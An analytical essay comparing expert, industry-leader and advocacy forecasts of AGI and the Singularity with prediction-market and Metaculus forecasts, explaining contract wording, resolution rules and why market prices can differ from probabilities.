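# Are expert and advocacy-group forecasts of the Singularity biased compared with prediction markets?

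## What is being forecast, and what bias means here

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people drive runaway technological change. Forecasters have been proposing dates for it for about sixty years. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build a machine that surpassed people in this way within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

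The modern sense of "Singularity" owes most to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's forecast and described the event as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He knew of the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. Vinge allowed for several routes, including computer networks, brain–computer interfaces and changes to human biology, so the date of human-level AI may differ from the date of his Singularity.

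The best-known dates come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. He repeated both in a Science Friday radio interview, *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), and explained how he calculated the first. He plots how much computation a constant dollar buys, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale over some eighty years. He estimates that matching a person takes about a trillion calculations per second, and he reads 2029 off the line. For 2045, he predicts that people will think partly in the cloud through a wireless link to the brain, which is a different kind of event from Good's explosion.

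### Measurable stand-ins

A forecast can be judged right or wrong only if people agree on whether the event has happened, and they already disagree about the Singularity. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that we are now in it, and Elon Musk said the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted their remarks with those of Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, who thought it had not arrived because AI systems were not yet setting their own goals or sustaining themselves. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted that the industry had not yet reached full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly helps build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. Good's argument depends on that loop, so on his account the announcements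 were early. Altman expects a gradual change that begins while people are still in control, so on his account the announcements were not necessarily early.

Almost nobody trades on the Singularity directly. Manifold's *How many years until the singularity?* (2022) is a rare exception, but it is tiny and uses play money. Its creator promised to try to close it when "a recursively self-improving AI outpowers the combined might of human civilization". One user reasonably asked what would happen if the AI were powerful but passive, with human operators still in charge. The market has shown an expected wait of 23 years from December 2022, which matches Kurzweil's forecast of 2045, but the closing rule is too loose for the match to mean much.

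Metaculus, a site that pools and scores forecasts without trading, has questions about events that are a little easier to measure. Its users expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first "weakly general" AI, which they date to September 2027. Adding the two gives January 2030, ten months before the site's median date for the first fully general AI. Medians do not strictly add, and different people answered each question. Still, it is odd for superintelligence to come before fully general AI, which suggests that users answer each question separately rather than from one shared picture of the future.

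Nearly all usable forecasts therefore concern milestones short of the Singularity. The most common is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across most cognitive work. People define that threshold differently. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived, while researchers said in recent papers that it had not (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*).

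Forecasting organisations try to define in writing what they are forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The panellists forecast when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, rather than when it will first exist.

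The main Metaculus question has four conditions, one of which involves robots. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the robotics condition makes the definition too strict and that the lack of any test of long, independent work makes it too lax. The charity encourages people to work on risks from AI.

Academic surveys use two other terms. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published researchers in autumn 2023. Some forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups had to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such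 as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers adopt.

The survey's median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. The two dates should be close, because occupations consist of tasks.

Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents on the automation question had first considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may also have counted adoption in the automation question, despite the instruction not to. That is an easy mistake to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which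 the question's wording rules out. The choice of question can therefore shift the researchers' forecast by 69 years when it is compared with a market's.

### Whose dates

Leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems see new models before anyone else and raise money on the promise of those models. Sam Altman expects AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, and his rivals say it will happen sooner, according to *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). 80,000 Hours considers company leaders the closest to right about recent progress, but also too optimistic.

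Published researchers know the technology, but a specialist in one family of algorithms may not be good at predicting how the whole field will develop. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, but that record comes mostly from near-term political events, and many of them know less about AI than the researchers do.

Advocacy groups campaign for measures such as slower development or stricter safety rules, and their arguments often include a date for AGI.

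The crowd forecasts come from Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey, describes Metaculus as a reputation-based system in which users earn scores for accuracy and the site weights and combines their predictions. Manifold is a market, but traders can withdraw its currency only as a donation to charity. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket stake real money.

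These groups overlap. Eli Lifland, a leader of the forecasting team Samotsvety, also worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes industry leaders as well as economists and policy researchers.

### From prices to dates

A prediction-market contract might pay 1 dollar if OpenAI achieves AGI before 2028 and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at *q* expects to collect *q* dollars, so buying at a price of *p* brings an expected profit of *q* − *p*. She buys when the price is below her probability and sells when it is above. Many such trades push the price towards a level where buyers and sellers balance, and observers read that level as the crowd's probability, so a price of 28 cents is read as a 28% chance. This reading ignores fees and the cost of tying up money for years, among other things.

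Octagon AI, a site that reports on prediction markets, listed Kalshi's prices for this contract in about March 2026. A Yes cost 28 cents and a No cost 73 cents. Buying both cost $1.01 and guaranteed a payout of $1, and the extra cent is the spread between buying and selling prices. The implied probability was therefore between 27% (1 minus the No price) and 28% (the Yes price). For AGI before 2030, a Yes cost 48 cents and a No cost 57 cents, which gives a wider range of 43% to 48%.

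A set of such contracts with different deadlines forms a ladder. Anything that happens before 2027 also happens before 2028, so a contract with a later deadline should never have a lower price. If it did, a trader could buy it, sell the earlier one and be sure of a profit, before fees. Kalshi's Yes prices were 16 cents for before 2027, 28 for before 2028 and 48 for before 2030. Subtraction gives the implied probability for each period: 16% before 2027, 12% during 2027, 20% across 2028 and 2029, and 52% later or never.

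The median of a timeline is the date by which the probability reaches 50%, and the interquartile range runs from the 25% date to the 75% date. On Kalshi's ladder, the 25% date falls around October 2027 if the probability builds up evenly through that year. The rungs stop at 48%, so the prices show only that the median and the 75% date fall after the start of 2030. Metaculus avoids this problem by asking users for a whole distribution.

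A forecast's median year also depends on whether it counts the chance that AGI never arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if that happens, a median year of 2050. Without that condition, the 50% point comes later, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). That is halfway between the panel's median of 2050 and its upper quartile of 2065, or roughly 2057.

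### Bias and gap

Bias is a systematic error in one direction relative to what happens, so a single miss does not establish it. Good, for example, claimed only better-than-even odds, and a forecaster who gives events a 55% chance should expect them not to happen 45% of the time. A gap is the difference between a group's forecast and the market's on the same question, regardless of which is wrong. We can measure a gap today by comparing the two forecasts, but measuring bias also requires outcomes.

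Over a set of questions that have come due, let *F* be the group's average probability, *M* the market's, and *Y* the share of events that happened. The group's bias is *F* − *Y*, the market's bias is *M* − *Y*, and the gap between their forecasts is *F* − *M*. The gap therefore equals the group's bias minus the market's, and does not depend on *Y*. The table works this through for twenty invented questions of the form "will AI do this by that date?", where a probability that is too high means a forecast that is too early.

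| Case | Group's average | Market's average | Came true, of 20 | Group's bias (points) | Market's bias (points) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40% | 40% | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the group wrong | 60% | 40% | 8 | +20 | 0 | +20 |
| Only the market wrong | 60% | 40% | 12 | 0 | −20 | +20 |
| Both wrong, opposite ways | 60% | 40% | 10 | +10 | −10 | +20 |
| Both wrong, same way | 60% | 40% | 4 | +40 | +20 | +20 |
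| Both wrong, equally | 40% | 40% | 4 | +20 | +20 | 0 |

Four rows have the same 20-point gap. In one of them, the group is unbiased and the market is too late. In another, both are too early, but the market is less so. Agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are unbiased either, since the gap is zero both when two forecasts are accurate and when they share the same mistake. Traders who read the same interviews with company leaders as everyone else could easily make the same mistake as the group, as in the bottom row.

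Two unbiased forecasters can differ widely on a single question. Suppose eight of the twenty events happen and the market gives 40% to each of the twenty. A better-informed group gives 80% to ten events, including the eight that happen, and 0% to the other ten. Neither is biased on average, yet they differ by 40 points on every question. Even a large gap on one contract may therefore reflect only a difference in what the forecasters know.

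For AGI itself, the outcome *Y* is not yet known, so nobody can directly calculate the bias in forecasts of its date. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

The observable gaps between forecasts run in opposite directions. In 2026, some laboratory leaders expected AGI within one to four years, the Metaculus median was November 2030, and surveyed experts gave medians of 2047 or 2050, depending on the survey. Whether it is plausible that experts are biased early therefore depends on which experts are meant. Compared with the Metaculus median, the laboratory leaders' forecasts are mostly earlier, while the surveyed experts' medians are more than fifteen years later. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gave a later median, 2047.

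The spread is too wide for ordinary uncertainty to explain. The interquartile range on Metaculus ends in October 2036, and the range for the institute's experts begins in 2039, so the two do not overlap. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap, although the robotics condition on Metaculus should make its date later, which would narrow the gap. Unless wording explains nearly all of it, at least one group's forecast is far off.

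## What prediction markets and forecasting platforms say about AGI dates

Over the past year, the crowd's median date for AGI has been as early as 2027 on one question and as late as 2036 on another. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from differences in how the questions resolve. Kalshi and Polymarket pay out when a company announces that it has AGI. Metaculus resolves its questions when a single AI system passes a list of tests. On Manifold, any user can create a market and choose its threshold.

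### Betting on an announcement

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI pays if "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, according to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from Solflare, a crypto wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts. The rule doesn't define AGI. Kalshi checks the outcome with OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has to agree that it has built AGI. In about April 2026, prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030, all slightly lower than in March. In June the figure for 2030 was about 45%.

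A second Kalshi ladder covers announcements by any company. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" do not count. A private firm qualifies if people can verify that it exists and at least two of about twenty listed news outlets have covered its finances or profile, so even a start-up could settle the contract. Kalshi also bars anyone with material non-public information from trading, so the people most likely to know about an announcement in advance cannot legally influence the price through trades.

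In about June 2026, this series of contracts implied a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. An announcement that pays out on the OpenAI contract should nearly always pay out here too, so the 26-point gap between 71% here and 45% on the OpenAI contract is roughly the implied chance that some other company announces AGI before 2030 and OpenAI does not. That seems high if the other company is a serious rival, because OpenAI would have to hold back from making the same claim about its own systems. It is more plausible if the other company is a small firm looking for attention.

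The prices for individual years are too unreliable to support much more than that. On 28 March, PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence* listed a 51% chance before April 2028 and a 48% chance before July 2028. A later deadline should never have a lower price, so if both quotes were live, a trader could have locked in a profit of about 3 cents before fees.

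The prices for later years are just as odd. In March, they implied a 1% chance that the first announcement would come during 2029 and a 5% chance for 2030. By June, those figures were 7% and 2%. Thin trading seems a more likely cause than news. Open interest across the contracts is tiny, so a few traders or old quotes can set each price, and it is hard to think of news that would make 2029 seven times as likely and 2030 less than half as likely.

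Polymarket has a contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027. It pays if OpenAI or "an official representative" declares that the company has built AGI. Information from OpenAI is the primary source for settling the contract, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, which compares the rules on the two exchanges, classifies the contract as having several sources and no rule for choosing between them if they conflict.

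Polymarket settles the contract through UMA, a system known as an optimistic oracle. An approved user proposes an answer and puts up money behind it, and the answer stands unless somebody challenges it within a set time. If the challenge persists, holders of UMA's token vote on the outcome. A few thousand token holders could therefore have to decide whether an ambiguous statement by an OpenAI executive was an announcement.

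The price on 3 June 2026 was 12%. Struct, a site that tracks trading on Polymarket, showed about $78,000 of total volume from 504 traders that month. The 2025 version of the contract had attracted $358,000 from 1,000 traders. Other bets on AI companies are far larger. Struct showed $3.15 million on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the end of June. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reported that traders had bet $6 million on the timing of Anthropic's IPO by late October. People will bet on AI when they expect an answer within weeks. The thin trading in AGI contracts limits what anyone can learn from their prices.

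A steady price on a contract with a fixed deadline also reflects a changed forecast, because less time remains. In about December 2025, The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of an OpenAI announcement during 2026 at 11% to 15%. Polymarket's price was still 12% in June, with only seven months left. If we assume a starting figure of 13% and a constant monthly chance, the implied chance rose from about 1.2% a month to about 1.8%, which means traders had become more confident that an announcement was close.

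### Play money on Manifold

According to The Information, traders on Manifold thought in December 2025 that AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. The Information described AGI as a system as smart as a person, which is closer to what most readers mean by the term than a company's announcement of AGI is. Whoever settles the market must still use a lot of judgment, because people who accept that description can disagree about whether a particular system fits it.

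Manifold has also had announcement markets, with looser wording than Kalshi's. One of them, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, began as a low-confidence prediction on the technology podcast *Hard Fork*. Under its rules, a claim by a top executive, such as Sam Altman or OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was enough. One user argued that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft would stop it from making the claim for years. Another replied that the company only had to say it. Neither argument depended on how capable the models were.

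The same page shows that one trader moved the price from 23% to 15% with a single bet of 500 in play money. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, statements by key executives also counted if they were made when OpenAI released the model. That market closed as No in August 2025.

One Manifold user made a market that included an entry on whether Metaculus's estimated date for AGI would be earlier than 2030 at any point during 2026. The estimate was May 2033 when the user recorded it on 24 December 2025.

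### The Metaculus tests

Each of Metaculus's AGI questions requires a single unified system to meet four conditions, so a company's press release is not enough to resolve it.

The conditions for "weakly general" AI are mostly tests that researchers cared about in the 2010s:

- The system passes a text-based Turing test hard enough to have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize, an old competition for chatbots. In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which.
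- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which common sense is needed to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

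The conditions for "general" AI are harder:

- The system passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges are trying to catch it out and can send images and audio as well as text.
- It answers at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large academic question set, and averages 90% across all of them.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.
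- Given a robot body and the instructions, it assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.

The model car tests robotics, because the question is meant to cover physical as well as intellectual work. This requirement makes the question different in kind from the announcement contracts. Even if a laboratory automated every desk job in the economy, the question would stay open until a robot had built the car.

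In both cases, users are forecasting when somebody will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the system. The testing requirement matters because AI companies have commercial reasons to report scores in programming and mathematics, but little reason to report how a flagship model plays a game from 1984. If nobody runs all the tests on a single system, the question may stay open long after a system could have passed. This may partly explain why the median date for weakly general AI was still 3 September 2027 in mid-2026, when models were solving research problems in mathematics.

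In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI was about 2070. By December 2025 it was May 2033, and by July 2026 it was 8 November 2030, with an interquartile range from March 2028 to October 2036. The July median was still ten months outside the range the Manifold user had asked about. It also predates the release of GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model discussed next.

### Superintelligence, and what comes after

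The Metaculus question closest to a forecast of the Singularity is about the delay between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. The median forecast is 28 months, but forecasters disagree very widely. The lower quartile is about eight and a half months, fast enough to resemble Good's intelligence explosion, and the upper quartile is 117 months, or nearly ten years. Only 357 people have answered this question, compared with about 1,900 for the one on general AI.

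In a group of much smaller questions, users forecast the world five years after AGI, and their answers are surprisingly moderate given how soon the site's users expect superintelligence. The median forecast for annual growth in the world economy is 7.4%, with quartiles of 3.4% and 11.6%. The median rate would double the economy in about ten years. That would be extraordinary for the whole world, but China grew faster than that for decades without a Singularity. Users give a 4.5% chance that people will have uploaded a human mind by then.

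The median forecast is that 39.7% of the American population will be employed, down from roughly 60% today. Users give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct, although forecasters have little incentive to predict extinction, since they would not be alive to benefit from the points.

Only 35 people answered the question on growth and 28 the one on employment, so these medians reflect the views of a few enthusiasts more than those of a crowd. They are still a useful check on what an early AGI date implies. Somebody can expect AGI in 2030 and a fast-growing but recognisable economy in 2035, so adding a few years to a crowd's AGI date doesn't give its date for the Singularity.

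### "I do think we're there"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman's remarks at the launch briefing were the kind of statement that the announcement contracts' rules handle badly. He told reporters that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model" and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, but said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI: "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Tech Trenches, *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*). That spring he had described himself as "basically 70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

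Under the natural reading of Kalshi's rule, Brockman's remarks were not enough to count as an OpenAI announcement of AGI. He said "for me personally", a phrase people use when they do not want to speak for their employer, and he left the judgement to users, which would be unusual in an announcement of an achievement. A trader holding Yes on the contract could reply that Brockman is OpenAI's president and was speaking at its official launch. Axios also treated his words as the company's, attributing the AGI-era line to OpenAI in its headline.

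The case for Yes is even weaker under the longer rule on the any-company ladder. "Welcome to the AGI era" does not state that the company has achieved, attained, reached or developed anything. "We're there" comes closer, since he was answering a question about AGI, but it is not explicit or official in the way the rule requires.

Polymarket's wording is more favorable to Yes. A company president is surely an "official representative", and credible outlets did report that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. The dispute would be over whether stating a belief counts as announcing a fact, and the rule gives UMA's voters no guidance on that. On 7 September, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still advertised what crypto bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027, which suggests that the Polymarket contract was still open four days after the briefing. It is unclear how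 far prices moved that week, or whether Kalshi ever ruled on the remark.

The same sentence would very probably have resolved Manifold's 2025 market to YES if the market had not expired eight months earlier. The market's rule required only a claim from a top executive and mentioned Brockman by name. On Metaculus, his opinion made no difference because he had not shown a system passing the four tests.

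The evidence that OpenAI published with Astra did not settle the matter either. Tech Trenches lists 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Of OpenAI's tests, GDPval is the closest to the company charter's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A high GDPval score wouldn't have proved AGI, as Tech Trenches concedes, because the test consists of one-off tasks rather than whole jobs. However, none of the announcement contracts required a score on any test.

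Jensen Huang's remarks pose a similar problem. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day. Huang praised the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra, after deleting an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). Huang does not represent OpenAI, so his post could not settle a contract about OpenAI. A statement from Nvidia could in principle settle the any-company ladder, but Huang was crediting another firm's model.

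Huang's March remark came closer to settling the any-company ladder because he said "we". The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked when an AI system would be able to start, grow and run a successful technology company, and Sherwood News quotes Huang's reply as "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He added that the company might be worth a billion dollars only briefly, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. The ladder was still trading in June, so the remark had not settled it. TechSpot reports that he has also called the AGI milestone senseless.

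### How much the wording matters

A price on an announcement mixes two forecasts, one about the technology and one about what a company will say. Let *a* be the probability that OpenAI has AGI by the deadline, on whatever definition the reader prefers. Let *s* be the chance that it announces AGI if it has it, and *h* the chance that it announces AGI if it does not. If we ignore the other things that affect prices, the price *p* should be

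*p* = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *h*,

which we can rearrange to give *a* = (*p* − *h*) / (*s* − *h*).

Suppose the price is 45%, as it was for OpenAI before 2030. A trader who expects hype might set *s* at 90% and *h* at 20%, so the price implies a 36% chance of AGI. Another trader might expect OpenAI's lawyers to keep AGI quiet and set *s* at 60% and *h* at 5%, so the same price implies a 73% chance. These inputs are invented, but both pairs are plausible, and traders can't tell from the price alone which is right. Brockman's and Huang's remarks are some evidence that *h* is not close to zero for loose claims, though Kalshi's stricter wording should lower it.

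The value of *s* also depends on things that have little to do with AI. Until April 2026, for instance, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were tied to whether OpenAI had reached AGI. A change in a commercial agreement can therefore alter the right price for the prediction-market contract even if the models stay the same.

Metaculus avoids this problem, but its lists of criteria have biases of their own. Sarma and colleagues argue in their RAND report that narrow criteria make crowd forecasts earlier. A system trained to do well on a fixed set of exam questions or programming puzzles may pass while remaining poor at much of what people do at work. The argument is convincing for the exam questions and programming puzzles, which are the sort of task language models learned to do first, but less so for the adversarial Turing test, because the judges can ask about anything for two hours.

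The robotics condition, by contrast, makes the forecast date later. The question resolves only when all four conditions are met, so its date can't be earlier than that of the slowest condition. Someone who expects AI to do all intellectual work by 2028, but doubts that a robot will build the model car before 2033, has to enter 2033. Even if no condition is especially slow, meeting all four by a given date is harder than meeting any one of them. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met by some date and the four are independent, the chance that all are met by then is 0.8⁴, or 41%. They are not independent, because one advance can help with several tests, so the true figure would lie between 41% and 80%.

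It is hard to say which effect is larger for general AI. The weakly general AI question has no robotics condition, so RAND's argument applies more strongly to it, although the old-fashioned tests and the need for somebody to run them may add a delay. Here are the crowd's main questions side by side.

| Question | What closes it as Yes | Crowd's figure | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests, none of them physical | Median 3 September 2027 | July 2026 |
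| Kalshi, any company | An explicit, official announcement | 64% before 2029 | June 2026 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes four tests, one of them in robotics | Median 8 November 2030 | July 2026 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces AGI | About 45% before 2030 | June 2026 |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or its representative announces AGI | 12% before 2027 | June 2026 |
| Manifold, AGI | A system as smart as a person | Even odds of before or after 2036 | December 2025 |

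The two Metaculus questions give the cleanest estimate of how much wording matters, because they are on the same site and draw crowds of similar size. Their medians are three years and two months apart. In December 2025, the forecasts for Metaculus's general AI and Manifold's AGI were about three years apart, but the crowds differed as well as the definitions. On Kalshi, replacing "OpenAI" with "any company" moves the halfway date from after the start of 2030 to before the start of 2029.

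These differences are large for anyone trading the contracts, but small beside the roughly sixteen years between Metaculus's median and 2047, the date AI researchers gave for HLMI. Wording could still explain the larger gap, because the crowd questions all depend on a claim, a short list of tests or a loose comparison with a person, whereas HLMI covers every task. The crowds have not forecast anything that demanding, so their dates cannot show when they would expect HLMI.

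## Why a market price can differ from the probability of AGI

Even if a contract defined AGI perfectly and all traders agreed on the probability of AGI, the price could differ from that probability. Reading a price of 45 cents as a 45% chance assumes that traders lose nothing by waiting for their money and that a dollar will be worth as much to them with AGI as without it. Neither assumption is safe for a bet that takes years to settle.

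### Money locked up for years

Suppose every trader believes AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within nine years, a contract on it settles then, and a savings account pays 4% a year. A dollar in nine years is worth 1/1.04⁹ today, or about 70 cents. A Yes is therefore worth 0.60 × 0.70, or 42 cents, and a No is worth 0.40 × 0.70, or 28 cents.

Suppose the Yes price is 55 cents. Yes costs 13 cents more than it is worth, and No, at 45 cents, costs 17 cents more than it is worth, so everyone leaves their money in the savings account and the price doesn't move. The same happens at any Yes price from 42 cents up to 72 cents, where No falls to the 28 cents it is worth. The price can therefore be as much as 18 points below the probability everyone believes, or 12 points above it, without anyone gaining by correcting it.

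People who already hold contracts have a reason to sell. At a price of 55 cents, both Yes and No holders would rather have the cash. If they trade with each other, both positions close and the exchange releases the dollar that backed them. This may be one reason so little money is outstanding in AGI contracts.

The distortion is largest for long shots, where it mostly pushes prices up. If everyone in the same market believed the chance was 5%, Yes could trade anywhere from 4 to 33 cents. Real AGI contracts pay Yes as soon as the announcement comes but pay No only at the deadline. Yes buyers therefore expect a shorter wait, which raises the bottom of the range.

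Exchanges can narrow the range by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi pays a variable rate of 3.5% a year on both cash and positions, down from 4.05% when the payments began. In the nine-year example, 3.5% would shrink the range to roughly 57 to 62 cents, and a rate equal to the savings account's would close it. But only eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250 earn the interest. Kalshi also calculates it from the last traded price, which may be old if few people trade the contract.

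Polymarket pays traders 4% a year on their positions in selected events, to keep "long-term pricing accurate", it says. In March 2026 it listed thirteen such events, all political, including the 2028 presidential election. Anyone who bets on AGI there therefore loses the interest their money could have earned elsewhere until the contract settles. That loss is small on a contract that expires within months, so it moves the price only slightly. In June, for example, traders who believed OpenAI had a 10% chance of announcing AGI before 2027 could have left the price at 12 cents instead of 10.

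### What a dollar is worth after AGI

Let *p* be the probability that a trader gives to AGI, and let a dollar be worth *k* times as much to her if AGI arrives as if it does not. If she buys a Yes at price *x*, she gives up *x* dollars in both worlds, which costs her *x*(*pk* + 1 − *p*) on average. In return she gets one dollar in the AGI world, which is worth *pk* on average. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, the most she will pay is therefore

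*x* = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* at 60% and *k* at 0.5, this comes to 0.3/0.7, or 43 cents. An observer who reads the price as a probability would conclude that she thinks AGI is less likely than not.

The usual reason for *k* to be below 1 is that AGI might make people much richer, and an extra dollar matters less to a rich person. On a common assumption (log utility), a trader who expects AGI to let her spend ten times as much would value an extra dollar a tenth as much if AGI arrived. She would pay only 13 cents for a Yes that she thinks has a 60% chance of paying. If AGI kills everyone, *k* is zero and the contract is worthless, however likely AGI is. In all these cases, the market price makes AGI look further away than traders believe.

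However, *k* could also be above 1. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which automation moves income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so dollars held then bring a claim on much of the economy's later income.

A programmer who expects to lose her job if AGI arrives may buy a Yes contract as insurance, since it pays out when she needs money. Like a homeowner buying fire insurance, she may pay more than the expected payout. If she thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving, and a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if it did, she would pay up to 75 cents for a contract that pays $1. If most bettors are like her, the market price will be higher than the probability they assign to AGI.

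### Long shots and distant deadlines

Bettors tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern that economists first documented in horse racing and call the favourite–longshot bias. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) looked for this bias in a large set of prediction-market trades. They found that prices were reasonably accurate when a contract was close to expiry. For more distant events, traders paid too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, as the paper's model predicts.

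*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reviews studies of whether events priced at 30 cents happen about 30% of the time, and describes their conclusions as broadly positive but mixed. One study of American elections, for example, found that prices were reasonably accurate overall but had systematic errors at extreme probabilities.

If the bias applies to AGI contracts, those with early deadlines are overpriced and those with late deadlines are underpriced. Kalshi's 15% for an OpenAI announcement before 2027 would be too high, and its 73% for an announcement by any company before 2031 would be too low. The bias should distort the median least, because it changes direction somewhere in the middle, so the date at which prices cross 50% is more reliable than the date at which they cross 10%.

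### Whose belief a price measures

Traders disagree, and a price need not equal their average belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2006) worked out what we can infer from a price if traders care only about expected profit. Suppose they have equal budgets and spend everything on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of *p*, a dollar buys 1/*p* Yes contracts or 1/(1 − *p*) No contracts. Every Yes needs a matching No, so the market balances when the share of traders buying Yes is *p*.

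A price of 20 cents then means that a fifth of traders put the chance above 20%, but we can't tell from the price how far above. If that fifth put it at 60% and everyone else puts it at 5%, the average belief is 16%. In general, if the price is *p*, the average belief can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², and the price is the midpoint of that range.

Manski's result depends on people betting their whole budget on the slightest edge, which few sensible people do. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* with conditions under which the price equals the average belief, and showed that the two are usually close in a broader class of models. One such condition is log utility, which makes each trader's bet proportional to her wealth and to the gap between her belief and the price, so the bets balance when the price equals the average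 belief. In the example above, that price would be 16 cents if everyone were equally rich.

The reply is convincing about typical traders, but the average is weighted by traders' money. A trader with a hundred times the wealth counts a hundred times as much, and in a market this small, a single enthusiast can shift the average a lot.

In June 2026, a Yes contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 cost about 45 cents on Kalshi. The table shows what traders could have believed at that price under each distortion separately.

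| Assumption | Belief consistent with a price of 45 cents |
|---|---|
| No distortion | 45% |
| Savings earn 4%, positions earn nothing | 37% to 52% |
| Savings earn 4%, positions earn 3.5% | 44% to 46% |
| A dollar is worth half as much if the event happens | 62% |
| A dollar is worth twice as much if the event happens | 29% |
| Traders bet their whole budgets, as in Manski's model | An average between 20% and 70% |

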